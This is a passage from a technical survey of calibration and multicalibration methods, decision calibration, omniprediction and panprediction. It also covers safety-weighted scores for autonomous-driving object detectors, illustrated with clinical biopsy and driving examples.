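3. Repeat with the new predictions until the error on held-out data stops falling.

MCGrad's trees take the prediction as one of their inputs, so a single branch can isolate a group split by predicted value, as multicalibration requires. For example, a branch can isolate people under 30 in one country with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Correcting one such group can create errors in another, so the procedure repeats. If the first round doesn't reduce error on held-out data, MCGrad keeps the original predictions.

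On 11 public data sets, MCGrad reduced the error of the worst group in a very large, automatically generated set by 56.1% on average, compared with 9.6% for isotonic regression and 1.4% for the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. On the short lists of groups that Hansen and colleagues had used, the reductions were 54% for MCGrad, 16% for isotonic regression and 36% for the Hébert-Johnson algorithm, although MCGrad was not given those lists. Tax and colleagues conclude that their results contradict two of Hansen and colleagues' observations: that isotonic regression is often competitive, and that practitioners may have to trade accuracy for multicalibration.

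The disagreement is partly about measurement. Tax and colleagues divide a group's error by the amount that chance would produce, so their measure reflects the strength of the evidence for an error as well as its size. If half the members of a group have the outcome, a gap of 1 point is about 0.6 standard errors in a group of 1,000 and 6.3 in a group of 100,000. Their largest data sets have 3.2 million rows, while the largest table in Hansen and colleagues' study has about 200,000. MCGrad reduced the measure by 93% on one of those largest data sets, but by only 2.8% on the medical expenditure survey, where Hansen and colleagues also found little to repair. The two studies are consistent if MCGrad can use large data sets to find and correct errors that would be undetectable in smaller ones.

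Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In live trials of 27 models, the MCGrad version did significantly better in 24 cases than the existing version, which used Platt scaling, a simple correction that ignores groups. On another Meta platform, MCGrad improved the log loss, a proper scoring rule, for 88.7% of 120 models. The median improvement was 1.39%. In a later round with 65 models, 80.3% improved, but for the worst tenth the loss rose by at least 1.75%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and found that most had mismatched training and test data.

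These production figures measure performance over all cases. They are good evidence that MCGrad makes Meta's models more accurate, but the evidence that it protects particular groups comes from the public data sets.

After MCGrad's release, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon proved that its style of repair achieves multicalibration for every test in a chosen class, provided that the trees can express the necessary corrections and the final predictions are rounded. Without rounding, the calibration error can be arbitrarily large, because tiny differences between scores can leave almost nobody at each score to average over. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon don't claim that the method needs less data than older ones, since more expressive trees need more examples.

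### Groups that the records don't describe

MCGrad can search only among groups that its features describe. In medical imaging, the group that matters may not be recorded. A label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours in different parts of the lung, and a classifier may fail on one type, as in Tosh and Hsu's example. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) calls this hidden stratification and reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

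The best-known example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray, and the classifier did better on patients who had one. But a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed. Suppose that 80% of the collapsed lungs in a test set have drains, and the classifier detects 95% of those and 60% of the rest. It detects 88% overall but misses 40% of the patients who still need a diagnosis. Testing it on untreated patients alone would reveal the problem, but someone would first have to record which X-rays show a drain.

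Oakden-Rayner and co-authors used three methods to find such groups. Experts can add more detailed labels in advance, an auditor can look for patterns among the classifier's mistakes, or an algorithm can sort the images into clusters and compare their error rates. Clustering doesn't require anyone to know what to look for.

Later researchers have mostly formed clusters from the classifier's own internal representation of each image. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore variation irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as differences in how a machine took the image. If such variation causes failures, the internal representation may no longer contain the information needed to group the affected images. Many methods can improve a classifier's performance in its worst group, but they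 assume that someone can at least roughly identify the groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) proposes CAPRA, a method for identifying the relevant groups when the patient information that would define them is missing.

A high error rate in a group found by searching for errors needs to be confirmed on fresh data. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10% everywhere, and an algorithm divides 20,000 images into 200 clusters of 100. By chance alone, the worst cluster will typically have an error rate of about 19%. On new images from that cluster, the rate would fall back to around 10%, whereas a real failure would persist.

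### More groups, fewer examples in each

Adding groups of a fixed minimum size takes few extra examples, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but making the groups smaller takes many more. If a hospital system has records of a million patients, 5% of whom have a heart attack, its estimate of each group's heart attack rate becomes less precise as it divides the patients into smaller groups.

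| Division of a million patients | Patients in each part | 95% margin of error on a rate of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 groups | 5,000 | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 groups | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 groups, each split into ten score bands | 100 | 4.3 points |

With 100 patients in each part, the margin of error is almost as large as the rate, so an algorithm that corrected every apparent error would mostly be fitting noise. Multicalibration encounters this problem sooner than multiaccuracy because it also divides each group by predicted value.

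Researchers therefore set a minimum size for the combinations of group and score band that they test. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, the algorithm skips any combination with less than 0.1% of the sample and is designed to bring the error in the others within 1 percentage point. That target is realistic only if the sample is large enough. In a sample of 100,000, the smallest permitted combination has 100 patients, and if a fifth of them have the outcome, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

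Hansen and colleagues also describe the opposite risk, that if all the groups are large, the guarantee may be little better than ordinary calibration. A minimum group size of 5,000 patients would exclude a group of 4,000 older immigrant women from one ethnic minority. These women would still belong to larger groups, such as all older women, but opposite errors for other members could hide the errors in predictions for them.

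A statistical model can extract more information from the available examples. *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021) uses one to estimate a predictor's performance in each group, instead of relying only on direct counts. In a partly simulated task and a hospital readmission task, its estimates were more accurate and less variable, especially for small groups. However, the extra precision depends on the model's assumptions. If a small group differs from the others in a way the model doesn't allow for, the estimate may smooth away the error the test was meant to find.

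## Decisions and their costs as tests

Suppose a clinic uses a predictor to decide which skin lesions to biopsy, and considers a missed cancer 99 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If a lesion has probability q of being malignant, the expected harm is 99q from leaving it alone and 1 − q from a biopsy, where one unnecessary biopsy counts as 1. These are equal at q = 0.01, so the clinic should biopsy when the probability is 0.01 or more.

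If the predictor gives 0.005 to a lesion whose true probability is 0.02, the clinic does not biopsy it, and the expected cost is 1.98 instead of the 0.98 it would be with a biopsy. This error of 0.015 therefore adds as much expected cost as one unnecessary biopsy. If the predictor gives 0.6 to a lesion whose true probability is 0.9, the error is 20 times as large but adds no cost, because the clinic does a biopsy either way.

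If a miss causes a loss of M and a false alarm a loss of F, the threshold for acting is t = F/(F + M). A prediction on the wrong side of t adds (F + M)·|p*(x) − t| to the expected loss, and a prediction on the right side adds nothing. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. That person should carry it when the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the only forecast available is calibrated but far from perfect, 10% is still the best threshold.

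### From costs to tests

The clinic can't calculate what each error costs, because it doesn't know p*. But it can test the predictions by calculating the average cost it should expect if they are right, and later comparing this with the average cost it incurs. A malignant lesion costs the clinic 99 more than a benign one if the clinic leaves it alone, and 1 less if the clinic biopsies it. The gap between expected and actual cost is therefore |E[w(x)(p(x) − p*(x))]|, where w(x) is 99 for lesions the clinic leaves alone and −1 for those it biopsies. Dividing w(x) by 99 gives a weight between −1 and 1, as for any other test.

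*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) turned this comparison into a standard for predictors that serve many decision makers. Each decision maker has a loss function, which assigns a loss to every combination of action and outcome, and a best rule for choosing actions from predictions. A predictor is decision calibrated for a collection of loss functions if every decision maker in the collection can work out their average loss from the predictions. This must hold for their own best rule and for the best rule of anyone else in the collection with the same available actions.

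Decision makers' actual losses then equal the losses they expected, which is useful to a hospital that learns its patients' outcomes late or never. They also have no reason to use one another's rules. For example, a clinic with a cost ratio of 99 to 1 would gain nothing by adopting the threshold of a clinic with a ratio of 9 to 1. Its own threshold has the lowest expected loss by definition, and expected losses equal actual losses for both thresholds, so its own also has the lower actual loss.

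These guarantees hold on average over patients, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a clinic can't promise them to each individual. They also don't make a predictor informative. If 2% of lesions are malignant, a predictor that gives 0.02 to every lesion is decision calibrated for every loss function. The clinic would biopsy everyone and incur exactly the cost it expected, 0.98 per patient. So researchers usually start with a predictor that is already useful and repair it without increasing its squared error.

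### Why it helps to limit the number of actions

A lesion can be one of several types, so a more detailed predictor gives a list of probabilities, one for each type, that add up to 1. Full calibration requires that, among all cases with the same list, each type occurs as often as the list predicts. If the predictor rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are 8,008 possible lists for seven types and about 3 × 10²³ for 1,000 types, most of which would never appear twice in any data set.

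Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) show in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that checking full calibration requires repeated lists. They compare two imaginary worlds. In the first, each case gets a type drawn afresh from its predicted probabilities, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated. In the second, all cases with the same list get the same type, drawn once for that list, so the predictor is badly calibrated. The two worlds produce the same kind of data until a list repeats. By the argument behind the birthday paradox, a repeat takes about as many examples as the square root of the number of lists, and the number of lists grows exponentially with the number of types.

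A decision maker with K possible actions needs much less detail. The expected loss of each action is a weighted sum of the probabilities in the list, so choosing the action with the lowest expected loss divides the possible lists into at most K regions with flat boundaries. Only the average error in each region matters to this decision maker. Zhao and colleagues prove that checking every loss function with K actions is equivalent to checking every way of drawing K such regions. Flat boundaries are a simple class even in 1,000 dimensions, so the number of examples needed grows only polynomially in K, 1/ε and the number of types.

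The repair procedure works like multiaccuracy boost, except that each round finds the division into regions that has the largest total error and shifts the predictions in each region by the average error there. It takes at most on the order of K/ε² rounds.

For any single decision maker with K actions, a decision-calibrated predictor is as good as a fully calibrated one. Replacing every list in a region with the region's average list gives a new predictor with at most K different lists, each of which matches the observed frequencies. The recommended actions stay the same because a region with flat boundaries contains the average of its members.

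### Skin lesions and photographs

Zhao and colleagues tested the repair on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion images in seven diagnostic categories, using a classifier with about 90% accuracy. They considered a hospital that chooses between treatment and no treatment, with a high loss for leaving a malignant lesion untreated and a moderate loss for treating a benign one. Before the repair, the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the loss it expected from the predictions, but afterward the two almost matched.

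Another experiment used 500 random loss functions with three actions each. About five rounds of repair reduced both the average and the largest gap between expected and actual loss, and reduced them more than Dirichlet calibration, an established method for predictors with several classes. Actual losses fell slightly, and accuracy improved by about 0.4%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, repair still reduced the gap with 1,000 categories, but by less and with more overfitting. Dirichlet calibration, which worked with ten categories, failed badly with 1,000.

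The experiments are therefore better evidence that the loss estimates are accurate than that decisions improve. Random loss functions are also a poor model of a clinic's priorities, since they are as likely to penalise treating a melanoma as leaving it untreated. The hospital example is more realistic, but it uses only one loss function and one data set.

### Sharp thresholds are hard to check

Zhao and colleagues' theorem limits the number of examples needed but not the computing time. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum show that finding the worst regions is hard even with two actions. This task is equivalent to a well-known learning problem in which an algorithm must separate two kinds of noisy examples with a flat boundary almost as well as the best one does. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can do this in time polynomial in the number of classes. In their experiments,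 Zhao and colleagues replaced the sharp boundary with a gradual one and searched by gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find the worst error.

Standards that are easier to check can miss errors that matter. Class-wise calibration, for example, checks the predicted probability of each class separately. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum point out that an image predictor's probabilities for "cat" and for "dog" can each be calibrated while its probability for "cat or dog" is not. The table shows how this could happen with two types of skin cancer, A and B, and four equally common predictions.

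| Predicted A, B | True A, B | Predicted chance of cancer | True chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Among lesions with a prediction of 0.2 for type A, exactly 20% are type A, and the same holds for every other value and for type B. But a clinic needs to know whether a lesion is cancer of either type, and every predicted chance of cancer is off by 0.2. Patients with a predicted chance of 0.4 are more likely to have cancer than those with 0.6.

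Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum propose an intermediate standard called projected smooth calibration. It requires that, for every set of classes, the total predicted probability be close to the predictions of some perfectly calibrated predictor for that set. The tests use weights that change gradually with the prediction instead of jumping at a threshold, which makes checking feasible. With k classes and a permitted error of α, checking takes time that grows as k to a power of order 1/α. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in both k and 1/α.

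The exponent is thus of order 10 for an error of 0.1 and of order 100 for an error of 0.01. The clinic's threshold is 0.01, so predictions within 0.01 of calibrated ones could still put many lesions on the wrong side of it. The clinic would need an error much smaller than 0.01, which the method cannot check in reasonable time.

Sharp thresholds cause a related difficulty when the outcome is a number. An investor who dreads large losses can't calculate an expected loss from the average return alone. The usual solution is to predict the averages of several features of the outcome, such as the return and its square, and to write the loss as a weighted sum of these features. Some loss functions require a very large or even infinite number of features. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking decision calibration with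 m features takes at least on the order of √m examples if decision makers always choose the action with the lowest expected loss.

They avoid this by assuming that decision makers respond less abruptly. In the quantal response model from economics, people choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × expected loss), so better actions are more likely but not certain. The number of examples needed then depends on the number of actions and the tolerance but not on m. For a lesion with a 0.02 chance of being malignant, the clinic's expected loss, measured in unnecessary biopsies, is 0.98 with a biopsy and 1.98 without. With β = 1, the clinic would do a biopsy 73% of the time, and the other 27% would add 0.27 to its expected loss. With β = 5, it would do a biopsy more than 99% of the time, but a larger β also brings the rule closer to the sharp threshold that caused the difficulty.

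### Adjusting a score before using it

A clinic that distrusts a predictor's scores can adjust them, for example by treating every score of 0.005 as 0.02. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure miscalibration by the most that any decision maker could gain from such adjustments. The gain is zero for a perfectly calibrated predictor. But if every adjustment is allowed, no finite sample is enough to estimate the gain, because the scores may all be different, and an adjustment can then fit each outcome separately.

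*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) restricts the adjustments to a chosen family. The amount of data needed depends on how many different sets of scores these adjustments can move above a threshold. If d is the VC dimension of those sets, about d/ε² examples are enough to estimate the possible gain to within ε, and at least about √d are necessary.

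Even if the adjustments must be smooth, d is infinite. A smooth adjustment can keep every score close to 0.5 and still cross 0.5 at any scores. A decision maker with a threshold of 0.5 responds only to which side of 0.5 an adjusted score falls on, so smooth adjustments can select any finite set of scores. If the adjustments must instead preserve the order of the scores, then d = 1, because the only scores they can place above the threshold are all those beyond some cut-off.

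The Pool Adjacent Violators algorithm, the standard method for isotonic regression, also finds the single best choice among these adjustments. Suppose four equally common scores have outcome rates of 10%, 40%, 20% and 50%, from lowest score to highest. The middle two are out of order, so the algorithm averages them, giving 10%, 30%, 30% and 50%. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the result is about as good as any other order-preserving adjustment for every decision maker at once.

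For a clinic with a single threshold, an order-preserving adjustment has the same effect as moving the cut-off on the original score. Clinics with ratios of 99 to 1 and 9 to 1 can therefore share one adjusted score, and neither could do noticeably better by tuning its own cut-off. Isotonic regression performed well in several of Hansen and colleagues' comparisons, and this theorem gives a reason to use it when the ratio is unknown.

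### Competing with rules that see the case

A rival decision rule might use the case itself, for example by recommending a biopsy for every lesion wider than 6 millimetres. Gopalan, Adam Kalai and co-authors introduced omniprediction in 2022 to compete with such rules when the loss function is unknown in advance. An omnipredictor is a single predictor that works for a whole collection of loss functions. For each loss function in the collection, someone who acts on the predictions must lose at most ε more, on average, than the best rule for that loss function in a fixed collection of rivals.

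Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, reduce this to passing tests. For each loss function and each rival rule, one test measures how much more the rival loses than someone who acts on the prediction. In the simulated stream the predictions are the true probabilities, so no rival can do better and the average difference is at least 0. If the predictor passes the test with tolerance ε, the average difference on real outcomes is at least −ε, so the rival does better than someone who acts on the predictions by at most ε. A predictor that passes these tests satisfies loss outcome indistinguishability.

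Two simpler conditions are enough. First, the loss from acting on the predictions must be about the same on real and simulated outcomes, which is a form of calibration. Second, each rival's loss must be about the same on both. This is a form of multiaccuracy because a rival's actions depend only on the case. At the clinic with the 99 to 1 ratio, the 6-millimetre rule gives weight −1/99 to wide lesions and 1 to the rest. If both conditions hold with a tolerance of 0.01, no rival can be better than acting on the predictions by more than 0.02.

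For some common loss functions, including the squared and logistic losses, the weights are the rivals' outputs with the sign reversed, up to a constant. The predictor then only needs to be calibrated overall and multiaccurate for the rivals, which is a weaker requirement than multicalibration. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues build such a predictor by alternating between multiaccuracy repairs and recalibration, each of which reduces the squared error.

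### Good decisions with a wrong average

Most algorithms for omniprediction work by making the predictor accurate for many groups. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove that an omnipredictor doesn't need this accuracy and doesn't even have to get the overall average right.

In their example, each case is a string of random bits, and the outcome occurs exactly when the number of ones is odd. Each rival uses only one bit, which carries no information about the outcome, so a predictor that gives 1/2 to every case is an omnipredictor. Raising the prediction to 1 for the odd strings, while leaving the even strings at 1/2, makes half the predictions exactly right and can't increase anyone's loss. The new predictor is therefore also an omnipredictor, but its average prediction is 3/4 even though the outcome occurs only half the time.

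If these were the clinic's lesions, it would biopsy every patient under either predictor. With the new one, its decisions would be as good as any rival's, but it would budget for 0.25 unnecessary biopsies per patient and perform 0.5. The example also shows how little omniprediction guarantees when the rivals are weak, since a predictor that gave everyone 1/2 met the guarantee.

Passing the loss-based tests is a stronger requirement. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that any predictor that passes them also satisfies both simpler conditions. Their proof uses a neutral action, whose loss is the same whatever the outcome. Suppose the clinic can refer a patient to a specialist for a fixed fee, and one rival rule refers everyone. That rival's loss is the same on real and simulated outcomes, so any difference in the comparison comes from the clinic's own loss. If the predictor passes this test with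 tolerance α, its estimate of the clinic's loss is accurate to within α. Its estimate of every other rival's loss is then accurate to within 2α.

A buyer who wants only good decisions can therefore accept some predictors whose loss estimates are inaccurate. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that algorithms that pass the loss-based tests may do more than omniprediction requires.

Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, found that omniprediction needs only about 1/ε² examples, while a predictor that must be both calibrated and multiaccurate needs at least 1/ε^(5/2). In their experiments on simulated data and sales forecasts, methods that went through calibration also performed worse than direct ones. Casacuberta and colleagues add that the difference depends on checking calibration at every predicted value. The weaker form of calibration that decisions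 need doesn't slow learning.

### One cost ratio or many

Every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of cost ratios, so a predictor that does well at every cost ratio also does well on every proper scoring rule. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that, apart from logarithmic factors, learning such a predictor takes no more data than learning to minimise a single loss. Their method is deterministic, and Noarov and Roth also give optimal deterministic methods.

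This is possible only because the rivals come from a limited class. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that if any rule can be a rival, the largest excess loss lies between (E|p(x) − p*(x)|)²/210 and 2·E|p(x) − p*(x)|. Protecting every decision maker against every rival therefore requires a small average error, which is the problem targeted tests were supposed to avoid. If each case has ten measurements and p* is known only to vary smoothly with them, the average error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/12) in the number of examples n, so halving it can take 4,096 times as much data.

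*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) covers many groups as well as many loss functions. In its hospital example, an intensive care doctor who must act quickly may care only whether a yes-or-no prediction is right, while an actuary needs precise probabilities, and each is concerned with different patients. For each of them, a panpredictor does nearly as well on their group of patients as the best rival predictor for that group and loss function. The number of training examples required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups and rivals. As the allowed error ε shrinks, it grows as 1/ε² for randomised predictors and 1/ε³ for the deterministic ones the paper constructs.

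Their tests select the members of a group for whom the prediction is at most v and a rival rule's value is at most w, then check whether the predictions for those members are right on average. A decision maker with one threshold changes action only once as the prediction rises, so a single cut-off describes that person's weights. Combinations of cut-offs can approximate the weights for most other loss functions. Testing with cut-offs takes much less work than checking calibration at each predicted value separately.

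However, these guarantees put every loss on the same scale. If a missed cancer has a loss of 1 and an unnecessary biopsy has a loss of 1/99, an excess loss of 0.01 equals 0.99 unnecessary biopsies per patient, and the clinic could do about as well by performing a biopsy on everyone. To limit the excess to one unnecessary biopsy per 100 patients, the clinic needs a tolerance ε of about 0.0001. At a rate of 1/ε², that takes 10,000 times as many examples as a tolerance of 0.01. A panpredictor's permitted excess for a group with a share γ of the population is ε/√γ, so protecting a group of 1% equally well takes another 100 times as many. These are worst-case rates, and the clinic may need far fewer examples if it misses few cancers.

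A designer who knows the cost ratio can set the tolerance in units of unnecessary biopsies from the start and concentrate on predictions near one threshold. But the resulting predictor may be useless to anyone with a different ratio. Suppose it gives 0.6 to a lesion whose true probability is 0.02. At a ratio of 99 to 1, this adds no excess cost, because the clinic would also do a biopsy at 0.02. At 9 to 1, the threshold is 0.1, and the same prediction leads to a biopsy with an excess cost of 10 × 0.08 = 0.8.

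A small mistake about the ratio does less harm. If a missed cancer is really only 49 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the threshold should be 0.02 instead of 0.01. The mistake affects only lesions with probabilities between these thresholds, and for each one it adds harm equivalent to at most 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 unnecessary biopsies.

A designer who is unsure of the costs can therefore cover a range of ratios instead of all of them. Ratios from 20:1 to 200:1 correspond to thresholds between about 4.8% and 0.5%, so confusing a probability of 0.6 with one of 0.9 doesn't change the action of anyone in that range. Zhao and colleagues suggest that forecasters advertise which loss functions they have covered, so that decision makers can check whether their own is included. This predictor would not suit the actuary, who needs precise probabilities throughout.

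## Driving perception scored by the consequences of its errors

The clinic could specify how bad each error was because it chose between only two actions. A self-driving car chooses a path several seconds long, and how bad a perception error is depends on the car's speed, the object's position and what the car would otherwise have done. Researchers have tried several ways to account for this when scoring object detectors, the programs that turn camera images and lidar (laser scanner) readings into a list of boxes around nearby vehicles and people.

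### What the standard scores count

The usual score for an object detector is mean average precision, or mAP. To compute it, an evaluator matches the detector's boxes to boxes that human annotators have drawn. A real object without a match is a miss, and a predicted box without a match is a false alarm, or phantom. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that match real objects. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over classes such as cars and pedestrians.

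nuScenes, a widely used collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, has its own score, the nuScenes Detection Score or NDS. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, give the formula as

NDS = (1/10)·[5·mAP + Σ(1 − min(1, e))],

where the sum runs over five average errors e of the matched boxes, in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. Half the score is therefore mAP, and the other half measures how accurate the matched boxes are.

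Neither formula gives extra weight to a missed object that is close to the car or in its path. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) compare a parked car 50 metres away in an adjacent lane with a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Missing either one lowers recall by the same amount. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) checked this by deleting five vehicles at a time from nuScenes scenes. NDS stayed roughly the same whether the deleted vehicles were near or far, fast or slow.

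Like a chosen test class, the alternatives below count some errors more than others, but they are not formal distinguishers. They compare predicted boxes directly with annotated ones, instead of comparing real outcomes with simulated ones, so they need ground truth for every scene. But most of them can penalise each object or scene separately, so placing one car too near doesn't cancel out placing another too far away.

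### Change in the planner's behaviour

Philion and colleagues proposed measuring how much a detector's errors change the car's plan. The evaluator runs a planner, the program that chooses the car's path, once with the annotated objects and once with the detected ones. Their planner is a neural network trained on 1.2 million recorded trajectories, and it gives a probability for each position the car might occupy at each of several moments over the next few seconds. The score, called PKL for "planning KL-divergence", is

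PKL = Σ_Δ Σ_x P_Δ(x)·ln[P_Δ(x)/Q_Δ(x)],

where P_Δ(x) is the probability of being at position x after Δ seconds with the annotated objects, and Q_Δ(x) is the same probability with the detected ones. It is 0 if the two plans are identical.

Suppose only two positions are possible one second from now, and the correct plan gives a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. A phantom car straight ahead might reverse these probabilities, which would add 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76, to the score. A phantom car beside the road that changed them to 88% and 12% would add only about 0.002.

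Philion and colleagues then showed crowdworkers pairs of faulty detections that NDS and PKL ranked in opposite orders. In 79% of 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL about which was more dangerous, but some of their comments suggested they had misunderstood the difference between a missed car and a phantom one.

Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, calculated PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. Its rank correlation with mAP was 0.93 over all entries but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45, so the choice of score matters most when comparing the best detectors. One detector's PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30 at night although its mAP fell from 0.53 to 0.37, possibly because the streets were emptier and planning was easier. PKL also improved when they added more errors, from 217 with ten phantom vehicles surrounding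 the car at a distance of 3 metres to 179 with thirty. They suggest that the planner looks for a way through light congestion but stays still in heavy congestion.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, object that a change of plan is not the same as a cost. A wide detour around a phantom cone changes the path a lot but may do little harm, while a slight change of course can make the car hit a real cone. Their alternative, TIP, uses the planner's own utility function U(s, a), which gives the value of action a when the world is in state s. If a* is the best action given the true state, the effect of an error on the choice between a* and another action a is

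Δξ(a) = E_detected[U(s, a*) − U(s, a)] − E_true[U(s, a*) − U(s, a)].

TIP is the lowest value of Δξ over all the actions the planner considers.

In one of the paper's examples, driving on carries a penalty of 10 if the car hits a cone and 0 otherwise, while braking hard always carries a penalty of 5. The cone is actually off to one side, so driving on is better by 5. If the detector places the cone in the car's path, braking looks better by 5, and Δξ is −10. If the detector misplaces the cone but still keeps it clear of the car, Δξ is 0.

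Of these scores, TIP is the most like a distinguisher. Δξ is the difference between two averages of the same function, one over the detected world and one over the true world, much as a test's advantage compares a simulated stream with a real one. Choosing the action with the worst value resembles choosing the test with the largest advantage. Errors that don't change the comparison between actions don't affect the score, just as errors orthogonal to a test's weight don't affect its advantage.

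TIP's ratings depend heavily on the planner. Li and Yang consider a car travelling at 14 metres per second that fails to detect a stationary obstacle. If the car limits its braking to 4 m/s², it needs about 30 metres to stop. TIP then rates a miss at 30 metres as worse than one at 20, because the car would hit the nearer obstacle even if it detected it. But detecting the nearer obstacle would still let the car slow to roughly 9 metres per second before the impact, so the ranking makes sense only if a slower crash is not much better than a fast one. A car that can brake at 6 m/s² stops in about 20 metres, so the same misses have different consequences.

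Ten drivers judged 258 pairs of scenarios on which TIP and another score differed. They agreed with TIP 82% of the time against NDS and 61% against PKL. The detector, the planner and the road tests all came from Li and Yang's company, QCraft. Li and Yang warn against comparing scores from different planners.

### Geometric rules that need no planner

Geometric rules avoid this dependence by using only the boxes and the position of the car. The rule behind USC, short for "uncompromising spatial constraints", is that a predicted box should completely cover the real object as viewed from the car and should be no farther away. Liao and colleagues score each matched pair of boxes by

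USC = [Area(P ∩ G)/Area(G)] × [Π_i d_G,i / max(d_P,i, d_G,i)]^(1/3).

The first factor is the share of the real object's outline G that the predicted outline P covers in the camera view. The second compares the real and predicted boxes in the view from above, using the distances from the car to three points on each box: the closest point, the leftmost corner and the rightmost corner. Here d_G,i is the distance to point i of the real box, and d_P,i is the distance to the corresponding point of the predicted box.

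Suppose the back of a lorry is 20 metres straight ahead. If the detector places the lorry 1 metre too far away, each distance ratio is about 20/21, or 0.95. The predicted outline is also smaller and covers about 91% of the real one, so USC is about 0.86. If the detector places the lorry 1 metre too close, USC is 1. A score based on the distance between box centres would be the same for both errors.

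USC is also 1 if the predicted box is far too large, although the car might then brake unnecessarily. It has the same weakness as testing the hypothetical road-obstruction detector only on large obstructions, and it doesn't count missed objects or phantoms. Liao and colleagues therefore average USC over objects and classes, then give the result and NDS equal weight in a combined score, NDS-USC.

The same group's next score gives partial credit for every improvement. Ordinary detection scores often use intersection over union, or IoU, which is the area shared by the two boxes divided by the total area they cover. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, give each point of the real box a weight of

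ω(x, y) = [distance to the box's centre / distance to (x, y)]^α,

with both distances measured from the car. Writing W for weighted area and A for ordinary area,

EC-IoU = W(P ∩ G) / [W(G) + A(P) − A(P ∩ G)].

For example, take a car that occupies the road from 8 to 12 metres ahead, and ignore errors in width. Moving the predicted box 1 metre in either direction gives an IoU of 3/5, or 0.6. With α = 2, EC-IoU is 0.66 if the box is too close and 0.54 if it is too far away.

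But EC-IoU doesn't solve the problem of the two missed cars, because a missed car scores 0 whether it is 10 or 50 metres away. EC-IoU gives more weight to the near side of each car, but the weight at the centre of every box is 1, however far away the object is. Liao and colleagues designed it this way to rank predictions for the same object rather than rank objects by importance.

The weighting can still change a comparison. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared a car's own lidar with a system that adds roadside lidar at an intersection. With ordinary IoU as the matching rule, the roadside sensors raised mAP from 57.0 to 67.5 for objects visible from the car. With EC-IoU, they raised it only from 55.1 to 55.8. The combined system produced fewer phantom detections but tended to place vehicles slightly too far away.

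### How hard the car would have to brake or steer

Kaul and colleagues measure each error by the effort needed to avoid a collision, which does separate the two missed cars. If the gap is R, the closing speed is Δv and the car takes t seconds to react, the constant braking needed to avoid hitting an object moving at a steady speed is

a = Δv² / [2(R − Δv·t)].

The car covers Δv·t of the gap before it starts to brake, and stopping from a closing speed of Δv takes another Δv²/(2a). Setting the sum equal to R gives the formula. For objects that are speeding up or slowing down, Kaul and colleagues solve a longer version numerically. The score for a missed object, the maximum deceleration rate, is the hardest braking needed at any moment during the miss.

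The sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object is 2y/T², where y is how far the car must move sideways and T is the time left after the reaction. If both cars are 1.8 metres wide and the margin between them is 0.5 metres, their centres must be 2.3 metres apart.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, fails to detect a stationary car. For simplicity, the table uses the time to collision at constant speed.

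| Missed car | Braking needed (m/s²) | Steering needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres ahead, same lane | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 50 metres ahead, same lane | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 50 metres ahead, 3.5 metres to the side | 1.1 | 0 |

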